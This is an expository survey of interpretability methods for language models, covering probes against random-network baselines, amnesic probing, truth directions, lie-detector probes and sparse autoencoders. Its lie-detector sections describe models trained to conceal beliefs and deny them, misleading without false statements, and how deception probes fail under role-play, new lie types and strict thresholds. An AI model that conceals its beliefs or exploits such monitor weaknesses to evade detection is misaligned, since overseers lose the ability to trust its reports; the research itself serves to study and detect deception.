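The first experiment tested whether BERT encodes the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers took 1,000 sentences from IMDb, averaged the activations across each sentence's tokens, and trained a linear probe at each layer to tell positive from negative. They scored it by tenfold cross-validation, training the probe on nine tenths of the sentences and testing it on the rest, with a different tenth held out each time. The probe did much better than chance at every layer of the trained model. But its scores did not differ significantly from those at the same layers of BERTs with random weights, although the gap tended to grow towards the later layers.

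The random networks probably do so well because they still give each word its own pattern of numbers, so a probe trained on the averages can learn that sentences containing "terrible" tend to be negative.

In the second experiment, probes predicted the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences from a standard news dataset. Every layer again did much better than a baseline that always chose the most common tag. Only the middle layers did notably better than random BERTs, and by a much smaller margin. Much of the information about parts of speech is already readable from the embeddings and remains readable after passing through random layers.

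The third experiment repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's search for place coordinates on pythia-160m, a much smaller model. This time the null models kept the trained embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above, to test whether those layers added anything to the embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was about 25 standard deviations.

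### Why a tie with a random network does not show absence

In the sentiment experiment, the probe could read sentiment from every layer of BERT, and from the random networks too. BERT's activations therefore contain information about sentiment, but the experiment did not find that training contributed to it. The experiment could have missed such a contribution for several reasons.

A probe can score about the same on two networks for different reasons. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on untrained layers, while the MLP probe did slightly better on the untrained layers. But the linear probe's selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer, against 20.6 on the untrained layers, so it relied less on recognising individual words there. Accuracy alone could have suggested that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

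The amount of training data for the probe also matters. With plenty of examples, a probe can score highly on an untrained network by memorising them. A 2018 study by Zhang and Bowman, which Hewitt and Liang discuss, found that probes predicted parts of speech almost as well from untrained networks as from trained ones, but that probes on trained networks did clearly better when there were fewer examples to learn from.

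The researcher may also have looked for the property in the wrong form. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined probes on Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, worse than the 80% Garg got by recording who had placed each disc and ignoring all flips. A linear probe that classified squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, was right 99% of the time, compared with 81% when ignoring flips. The network did track the flips, but in a form that the first probe was not trained to detect.

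### How much of the map survived

The question "Where does the model encode the location of places?" assumes that the model encodes location at all. This assumption passed a test on pythia-160m, where a probe for location did better with the trained layers than with random ones. If the trained layers had contributed nothing, the probe would have done about as well with both, as it did for sentiment. The result supports the modest claim that training made location easier to read from the activations than from the embeddings or a random network.

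Even a small difference in R² can produce a huge Z, because Z measures that difference in units of the variation between null models, and random networks with the same embeddings give very similar scores. The paper describes the improvement as slight.

Nor does beating a random network rule out simpler sources of geographical information. Garg proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the score that some simple description of the input achieves, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

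(R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For places around the world, Garg based the floor on counts of short letter sequences in the names. These counts alone gave an R² of 0.61, presumably because neighbouring places often share a language. That is well above the 0.45 from pythia-160m's embeddings, although Garg used a different split of the data and also allowed nonlinear predictors. Probes on the larger Llama-2 models score well above the floor. With the ceiling set to 1, a probe that scores 0.91 recovers (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 77% of the gap between floor and ceiling. For places within New York City, however, the floor was 0.33 (margin of error 0.29 to 0.37), and the published probes scored 0.22 on the smallest Llama-2 and 0.36 on the largest. Those probes may have picked up little more than the borough names and street numbers in the text.

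Garg found a similar problem with published probes that predict a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2's activations. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, but a classifier given only the text of the conversations was right 92% to 98% of the time. The conversations were written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy can't show whether the model represents them.

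Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used static word vectors as a stronger baseline than spelling. These vectors summarise which other words a word tends to appear near in a large body of text. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the Llama-2 probes. Place names carry regional associations that have nothing to do with coordinates. For instance, the vectors for the names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors for the names of western places are closer to those for the names of American universities.

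Most of Llama-2's advantage over the word vectors came from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average location in a place's country gives an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 0.06 for one set of word vectors. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the probe's training data, predictions for that continent from both Llama-2 and the word vectors were worse than guessing its average location. Asking where Llama-2 stores its map of the world therefore assumes that it has one, which the probes have not established. Barenholtz claims only that readable coordinates are not enough to show that there is a map, not that there is none.

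Some probes provide much stronger evidence. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a linear probe that predicted the latitude and longitude of Manhattan street intersections, each with an R² of 0.988. On a random network with the same architecture, R² was 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, so about half the variance the probe explained depended on training. The probe still did not show that the model uses these coordinates.

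### Properties that the task does not need

A network can encode a property that its task doesn't require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs. They repeated the experiment for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

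They then ran all the networks on sentences in both tenses and trained probes to tell the tenses apart. For one typical architecture, the probe was right 82.8% of the time if the network had been trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% if it had been trained on ordinary ones. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Across all architectures and all three properties, probes recovered the useless property 72% to 83% of the time.

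Much of the probe's accuracy on tense came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random embeddings and retrained the networks on the full dataset, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in one architecture. But even with random embeddings, probes did better than chance, and whether tense had varied in training still made little difference.

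An artificial task shows the same effect without the complications of English. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to classify whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted a c at a random position in half of the strings, which didn't affect the answer. A probe could still detect from the activations whether a string contained a c. The probe did worse on networks whose activations had fewer dimensions, perhaps because they had less room for irrelevant details.

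### Removing a property to see whether behaviour changes

To test for use, a researcher has to intervene. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from the activations and check whether the model gets worse at its task. They train a linear probe to predict the property, then delete the directions that the probe relies on. For a single direction w, this means replacing the activation h with

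h − (w·h / w·w) w,

which no longer varies along w. They train a new probe on what remains, delete its directions too, and continue until no linear probe does better than always choosing the most common label.

Elazar and colleagues removed information from the last layer of BERT, just before it predicts words, and measured how its accuracy changed. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, it was right about 94% of the time. Removing the directions that distinguish 12 coarse parts of speech lowered this to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. A probe could also detect where phrases begin, with 85% accuracy, but removing this information barely changed BERT's word prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%.

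Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six data points can reveal only a very strong correlation, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence than the coefficient. They also show how narrowly a negative result can apply. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about a point, and removing them from the middle layers did more harm than removing them elsewhere. The method also deletes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers may recover the property from what is left.

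Positive results have a different weakness, which is that accuracy can drop simply because too much was deleted. To remove grammatical dependencies, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 directions from activations that have only 768. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. Deleting the chosen directions did more damage than deleting random ones for coarse parts of speech, but less for dependencies and fine-grained parts of speech, so the drop in accuracy for those two was no evidence that BERT used them.

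Two more precise methods gave clearer results. Mean projection deletes one direction per category, the difference between the average activation for that category and the average for all the others. LEACE removes all linear information about the property while changing the activations less. With both methods, removing any of the three properties did more damage than random deletion, which now had almost no effect. BERT's word prediction does seem to depend on coarse parts of speech, but removing them lowered accuracy by only 4 to 7 points, compared with the 32 that Elazar and colleagues had measured.

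A probe's weights are no substitute for intervening on the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe for true and false statements into smaller features and deleted some of them from the model. The features that best matched the probe's weights were often not the ones that affected the model's answers. Deleting features chosen by both their activity and the probe's weights changed the answers nearly three times as often as deleting features chosen by the weights alone.

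## Truth directions: what a language model believes

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's activations that separates what the model takes to be true from what it takes to be false. Researchers can check a part-of-speech probe against a grammar book, but they have no such reference for what a model believes. Labels of "true" and "false" record the facts, but a model may be mistaken about the facts or may state things that it represents as false. Researchers who look for a truth direction therefore assume that the model has some state resembling belief, and that their method picks out that state rather than another property that meets the same criterion.

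### Contrast-Consistent Search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth direction without labels, since people may not be able to label hard questions correctly. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

It turns each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as x+ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x− = "Are cats mammals? No". The model reads both, and the researcher saves the activations at the last token. The most obvious difference between the two groups is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, CCS normalises the activations, subtracting from each one the average of its own group. A linear probe then turns each activation into a probability p that the text is true. Training minimises the average over all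 pairs of

(p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would achieve that, but the second term would then be 0.25. Both terms are zero only if one text gets probability 1 and the other gets 0. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both and reported the better accuracy, which can't be lower than 50%.

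Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers, adjusted to balance the two options, were 67.2% accurate, and a probe trained with labels was 83.7% accurate. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The difference suggests that the model represented correct answers that it didn't give, but correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy just by being unusual.

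### Why any property can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-no property of the questions can be. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise, and consider a probe with p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. Its loss is

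(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

because h is always 0 or 1. This probe reaches the best possible loss by counting letters.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. It uses a corrected loss whose second term is the square of the smallest of p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". Its loss is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and it predicts "Yes". Subtracting each probability from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8, which leaves the loss the same but changes the prediction to "No". By choosing which questions to flip in this way, we can turn any CCS probe into a classifier for any property without changing its loss.

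The theorems do not show that a linear probe could read the number of letters from real activations, or that training would find such a probe. In practice, the result depends on which features stand out. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes CCS's hidden assumption that, once normalisation has removed the most salient difference within the pairs, the next most salient one is knowledge.

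### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this assumption on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In each pair of texts, one called a film review positive and the other called it negative. The researchers added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" in the other half. Like Hewitt and Liang's random tags, these words were unrelated to the real task.

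They trained CCS 50 times from different random starting weights. Its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes identified the added word 100% of the time. Two simpler methods also identified the word with high accuracy: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most, and clustering. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations still contained the sentiment, but the methods without labels had found something more prominent.

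In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her opinion as "positive" or "negative" at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that this problem will persist, since predicting text requires tracking what different people believe, and those beliefs are consistent under negation too. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the probes may only have detected whether "positive" or "negative" occurred twice.

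A third experiment avoids that explanation. The prompt gave a few examples in which Alice identified the topics of short texts, always giving the wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. It never stated her opinion on the final text. When that text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer, as Alice would, though they did well on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the correct topic. Accuracy stayed high for T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions. In the previous experiment, the methods picked up Alice's opinion from that model only after she repeated it several times.

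Consistency under negation may not explain CCS's original success. In Burns and colleagues' own results, PCA, which doesn't use consistency, was right 70.1% of the time, only 1.1 points less than CCS. Most of CCS's accuracy seems to come from comparing paired texts.

### Negated statements

Supplying labels does not solve the problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) followed an earlier study by Azaria and Mitchell and trained probes on LLaMA 30b's activations for labelled true and false statements. Depending on the layer, probes trained on other topics correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific statements but only 37% to 41% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on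 the negated scientific statements to between 53% and 60%.

CCS did no better when each pair consisted of a plain statement and its negation. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At one layer, the probe's average output was 0.99 for plain sentences and 0.01 for negated ones. The probe had learned to detect the negation, which normalisation was supposed to hide.

Researchers can add negated sentences to the training data, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. People can confidently label only settled claims, and the true ones are usually also commonly believed and easy to verify online. A probe for "commonly believed" would score very well on such a dataset but fail on the questions where people most want a truth probe, those where common belief is wrong or nobody knows the answer.

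### Evidence for truth directions

Some truth directions carry over to new subjects. Garg re-examined probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. Probes trained on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers were right 97% of the time about translations of Spanish words. A classifier given only the wording was right 49% of the time, so the wording can't explain the probes' accuracy.

However, the training data mattered a great deal. When Marks and Tegmark trained a probe only on "larger than" statements and tested it on "smaller than" statements, accuracy was 7% on a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% on one with 70 billion. You would expect a score of 7% from a probe that detects whether the first number is larger.

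The choice of layer also matters. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a linear probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, and they began to handle them well only in the middle layers. Levinstein and Herrmann probed late layers, so depth alone does not explain why their probes failed, although they also used an older model and nonlinear probes. Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions were much less reliable when checking a statement required arithmetic or counting.

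*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar mixture for Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each. So some direction works across these datasets, but training on only one of them may not find it.

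There is also some causal evidence. Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to find activations that affect the model's output, then probed those activations. The patching doesn't show that the truth direction within them affects the output. The deletion experiments in *Decodability is Not Causality* are more direct evidence that a model uses at least part of what a truth probe detects.

### Whether belief is the right notion

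*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a bare language model has no beliefs. It may represent that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but this is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this argument rests on a confusion between a system's goal and its means. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies. Similarly, tracking what is true may help a model predict the next word, and whether models do so is an empirical question.

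Even an accurate probe would not establish what a language model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not what the uncle believes. Similarly, a probe can extract correct answers from activations that do not function as beliefs in the model.

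*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), a later paper by the same two philosophers, proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate where the model is likely to know the answer, coherent across negations and rephrasings, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. A representation can meet each criterion to varying degrees. CCS optimises one part of coherence and labelled probes optimise accuracy, so neither tests whether the model uses the representation.

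A model's behaviour provides separate evidence about whether it has beliefs. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and tested whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, the predictions were accurate enough to make belief a useful description. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models give more consistent answers to related questions about what they believe. These results support the assumption that models have beliefs for a probe to find, but they don't show that any particular probe has found them.

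### Lie detectors and false alarms

A lie is commonly defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector works only if the speaker has a belief that the statement contradicts. Because it is designed to detect lies, it also misses deception that involves no false statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models reliably mislead in this way.

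A lie detector is useful only if it rarely flags honest text, so researchers usually set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at this setting. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a reply by the average score of its tokens. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a role-playing test.

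If one reply in a thousand were a lie, 100,000 replies would contain 100 lies. The corrected detector would catch 73 of them and wrongly flag 999 honest replies, so about 93% of its alarms would be false.

A high AUROC can hide this problem because it measures how well a detector ranks replies, not how it performs at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested AI agents under pressure and reported an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified information. The probe caught only 56.8% of cases with the threshold set to allow alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% with it set to allow 1%.

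A threshold may also fail on a new kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. One of these models used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers tested a probe of Goldowsky-Dill's type by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged. The median fell from 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.52 on the trained models, where guessing gives 0.5. The probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Its scores still partly separated lies from honest replies, but the threshold set on ordinary text was in the wrong place.

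The trained models may not have been lying. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained for such tests and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to conceal. A model can learn to deny something as a reflex. One earlier model, trained to treat the user as female, assumed in 23% of new situations that the user was male. To prove that a model is lying, a researcher must first establish what it believes, which itself requires a kind of lie detector. Test sets can therefore include only lies that some method can expose. Cooney and colleagues looked for hidden beliefs in their models' written reasoning, which partly explains why a detector that read this reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

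### Whose belief a probe detects

Role-play raises Alice's problem again. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) asked three models to play characters such as a flat-earther, and counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as an ordinary assistant. The test is well defined only because it stipulates that the assistant's belief counts, rather than the character's.

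Most existing probes did well on Llama 3.3 70B when the true replies came from the assistant and the false ones from the characters, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But a probe could do this by detecting the character's instructions. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both replies after those instructions, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to score false replies as more truthful than true ones. A probe trained on plain true and false statements in a chat format fell only from 0.899 to 0.885.

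The probes failed partly because they tracked whether a reply followed instructions. In another test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probes compared "(13)" with "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they tended to rate the wrong answer in the right brackets as more truthful. The exception had ranked replies backwards in other tests.

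Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on data that included cases where the instructions called for a false answer, so that obedience no longer correlated with truth. It scored 0.976 on the role-play test in which both replies came after the character's instructions. This is good evidence that better training data helps, but the tests for obedience and two similar confounders don't catch every problem. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe passed all three tests almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 on the role-play test.

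*Telling FIBS* (2026), which reports that probes can catch deception a model's text does not reveal, partly avoids this problem. It keeps a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the same answer ten times out of ten in a neutral setting. It then adds a hint towards a different answer and collects both honest and deceptive responses to the same hinted prompt, so that a probe can't infer the label from the prompt. The ten identical answers are good evidence of what the model believed before the hint. If the hint persuaded the model, however, it isn't lying when it gives the new answer.

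## Sparse autoencoders: which features a network has

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without first choosing a property to look for, as they must with a probe. The SAE breaks a network's activations into thousands of directions, called features, and researchers then try to work out what each one represents. Asking which features a network has assumes that its activations are built from a set of meaningful directions. It also assumes that training an SAE finds those directions and not another set that fits equally well.

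### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

SAEs are based on the idea of superposition, which is that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if only a few of them occur at once. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, each activation x has 2,304 numbers. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs that describe these activations with 73,728 latents, or 32 per dimension. A latent is a number z_j that the SAE computes from the activation, and it comes with a fixed direction d_j. An encoder computes the latents and a decoder adds up the directions:

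z = f(Wx + b), x̂ = c + Σ z_j d_j.

In the simplest version, f is a ReLU, so latents are never negative. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_j.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, so that most of them end up at zero. Without this penalty, almost any 2,304 directions could rebuild every activation exactly, and we would learn nothing about the network from them. Newer versions control the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps the k largest latents for each activation, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, between 80 and 320 latents were active at a time.

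The usual measure of fit is explained variance, which is R² applied to the rebuilt activations.

### How a feature gets its label and its score

The 73,728 latents are too many to inspect by hand, so a language model labels them. For each latent, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini to describe briefly what they had in common. They then gave a second copy of the model this description, 50 passages that activated the latent at various strengths, and 50 random passages that didn't. The latent's interpretability score is the share of passages that the second copy correctly classified as activating or not activating the latent, so guessing gives 0.5.

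Neither step can return "none", because minimising the loss always produces a dictionary of directions, and a language model asked for a description always writes one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) lists some labels for latents from networks with random weights. The examples that activated one latent most strongly all contained the letters "lat", as in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Its label began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts" and continued similarly.

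The score would probably expose a label as vague as that one, but it is less likely to expose a label that is merely too broad. Suppose a latent that fires only on "Paris" is labelled "European cities". The second model will correctly accept the passages about Paris and reject nearly all the random ones, because few of them mention any European city. Good latents can also have wrong labels. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

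Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave an early warning about labels drawn from top examples. Individual neurons in BERT seemed to encode a single, simple concept when the researchers looked at sentences from one dataset, but the pattern changed when they used another. Testing a label on weakly activating passages, as Korznikov and colleagues did, helps catch labels that fit only the strongest examples. If all the passages come from the same kind of text, though, the test can miss labels that fit only that kind.

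### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

In a real network, nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations. They generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They set the SAEs' total number of latents and the number active at once to match the data.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a version that learns features at several levels of detail, did about as badly. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so recovering them was possible.

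In a more realistic version, the most common features occurred in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE reached an explained variance of 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. SAEs can miss rare features because leaving one out barely increases the average error. This seriously limits their use for finding rare behaviour such as deception.

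The result also varies between runs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur when the same SAE is retrained from a different random start. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of problem underspecification, meaning that many explanations fit the same data, and suggests restricting the class of explanations. TopK's strict limit on active latents is one such restriction. It worked on the artificial data, but on real activations TopK did no better than the other types against the random baselines described below.

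### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with null models of three kinds:

- the original weights from before training;
- new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place.

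They also included a control that should yield nothing interpretable. They kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had Llama 3.1 70B label them. To score a label, they marked certain tokens in a passage and asked the model whether the latent fired on those tokens. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction was also broadly similar for trained and random networks. Among the smallest models, the random networks scored relatively poorly, which fits an earlier Anthropic result in which labels distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

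The score also failed to detect a bad SAE. On the 1-billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much worse than their standard SAEs but had similar interpretability scores.

One measure did separate trained from random networks. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens in its strongest examples. If p_t is the share that falls on token t, the entropy is

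H = −Σ p_t log p_t.

A latent that fires only on the token "tasks" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but tended to stay low in random ones, because many of their latents fired on only one or a few tokens.

The control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone doesn't make a feature abstract. The trained networks differed in having some latents with both high entropy and a high interpretability score, meaning that they fired on many different words that one description could cover. In the random networks, latents with higher entropy generally had worse scores, but averaging over 100 latents hides this difference.

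### What a random network preserves

An SAE trained on a random network may be describing it correctly. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is sparse and the columns of D are directions for individual words. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W outputs

Wx = (WD)z.

The sparse numbers z stay the same and only the directions change. If one entry of z was active only for the word "papers", an SAE can still find a direction for "papers" in the output. Heap and colleagues showed with small artificial networks that this can stay roughly true with nonlinear layers, and that random layers can even make their input look sparser.

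A random transformer therefore has features in this sense, so finding features in a network doesn't show that training created them. Even in a trained network, a latent for a single word may only reflect the token's embedding. Heap and colleagues leave open whether SAEs find something more in trained networks, and claim only that average interpretability scores don't show it. They also discuss a 2024 study of models trained on chess, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Chess is a better test because researchers can check features against the position on the board.

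### Frozen baselines

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the trained network and fixing part of the SAE at random values. A good score for such an SAE would show that the score doesn't depend on having learned that part. They used three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. The encoder can still learn when to use each one, so this baseline tests whether the directions have to be learned.
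- The frozen encoder has random weights that largely determine which inputs activate each latent. Only the thresholds and the decoder are trained, so it tests whether the SAE has to learn what its latents respond to.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets each one move slightly, keeping its cosine similarity with its starting point at 0.8 or more. It tests whether small adjustments are enough.

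The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from watching an ordinary SAE train. After 5% of training, its explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, although most of its directions had barely moved.

Besides reconstruction and interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues measured sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing selects the one or five latents that differ most between two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and trains a probe on those alone. Causal editing copies some latents from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about the city, such as that its language is French. The score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

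These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

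The average interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, so the usual measures can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They suggest that probing scores are high partly because a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will by chance contain some that correlate with almost any concept.

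### How close the baselines come

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure, so the claim that the baselines match trained SAEs relies on choosing the best baseline for each one. In the table, the frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does much worse on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder has the opposite problem.

With five latents, the best baseline scored 3.0% to 7.9% lower than the trained SAE across the models and layers tested. The gap is larger when measured as a share of accuracy above chance, because guessing already scores 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, where the gap was largest, the SAE scored 0.900 and the baseline 0.829, so the baseline lost about 18% of the accuracy above chance. Where the gap was smallest, it lost about 7%.

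Some of the gaps are too small to interpret. Chanin ran the standard measures five times on a single SAE, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. Two scores had to differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different when probing with one latent, and by at least 0.012 with five. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is 0.029 on one latent, which is within the noise, and 0.052 on five, which is well outside it. Retraining the SAE adds further variation. Over three training runs per SAE, Korznikov and colleagues found that the trained version did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing, 20 of 30 on causal editing and all 30 on explained variance.

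The causal editing results outside layer 12 are hard to use as evidence for either side. On layer 19 and on Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 and the baselines about 0.49 to 0.52. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would change no target facts and leave all the others alone. The baselines match the trained SAEs there mainly because neither can edit the facts.

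The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point can still reach 0.6 with a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the decoder has practically no chance of aligning closely with any given feature, but a similarity of 0.6 is about 30 times the typical random value. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a learned direction, the causal editing score fell only to 0.681 and the one-latent probing score to 0.637.

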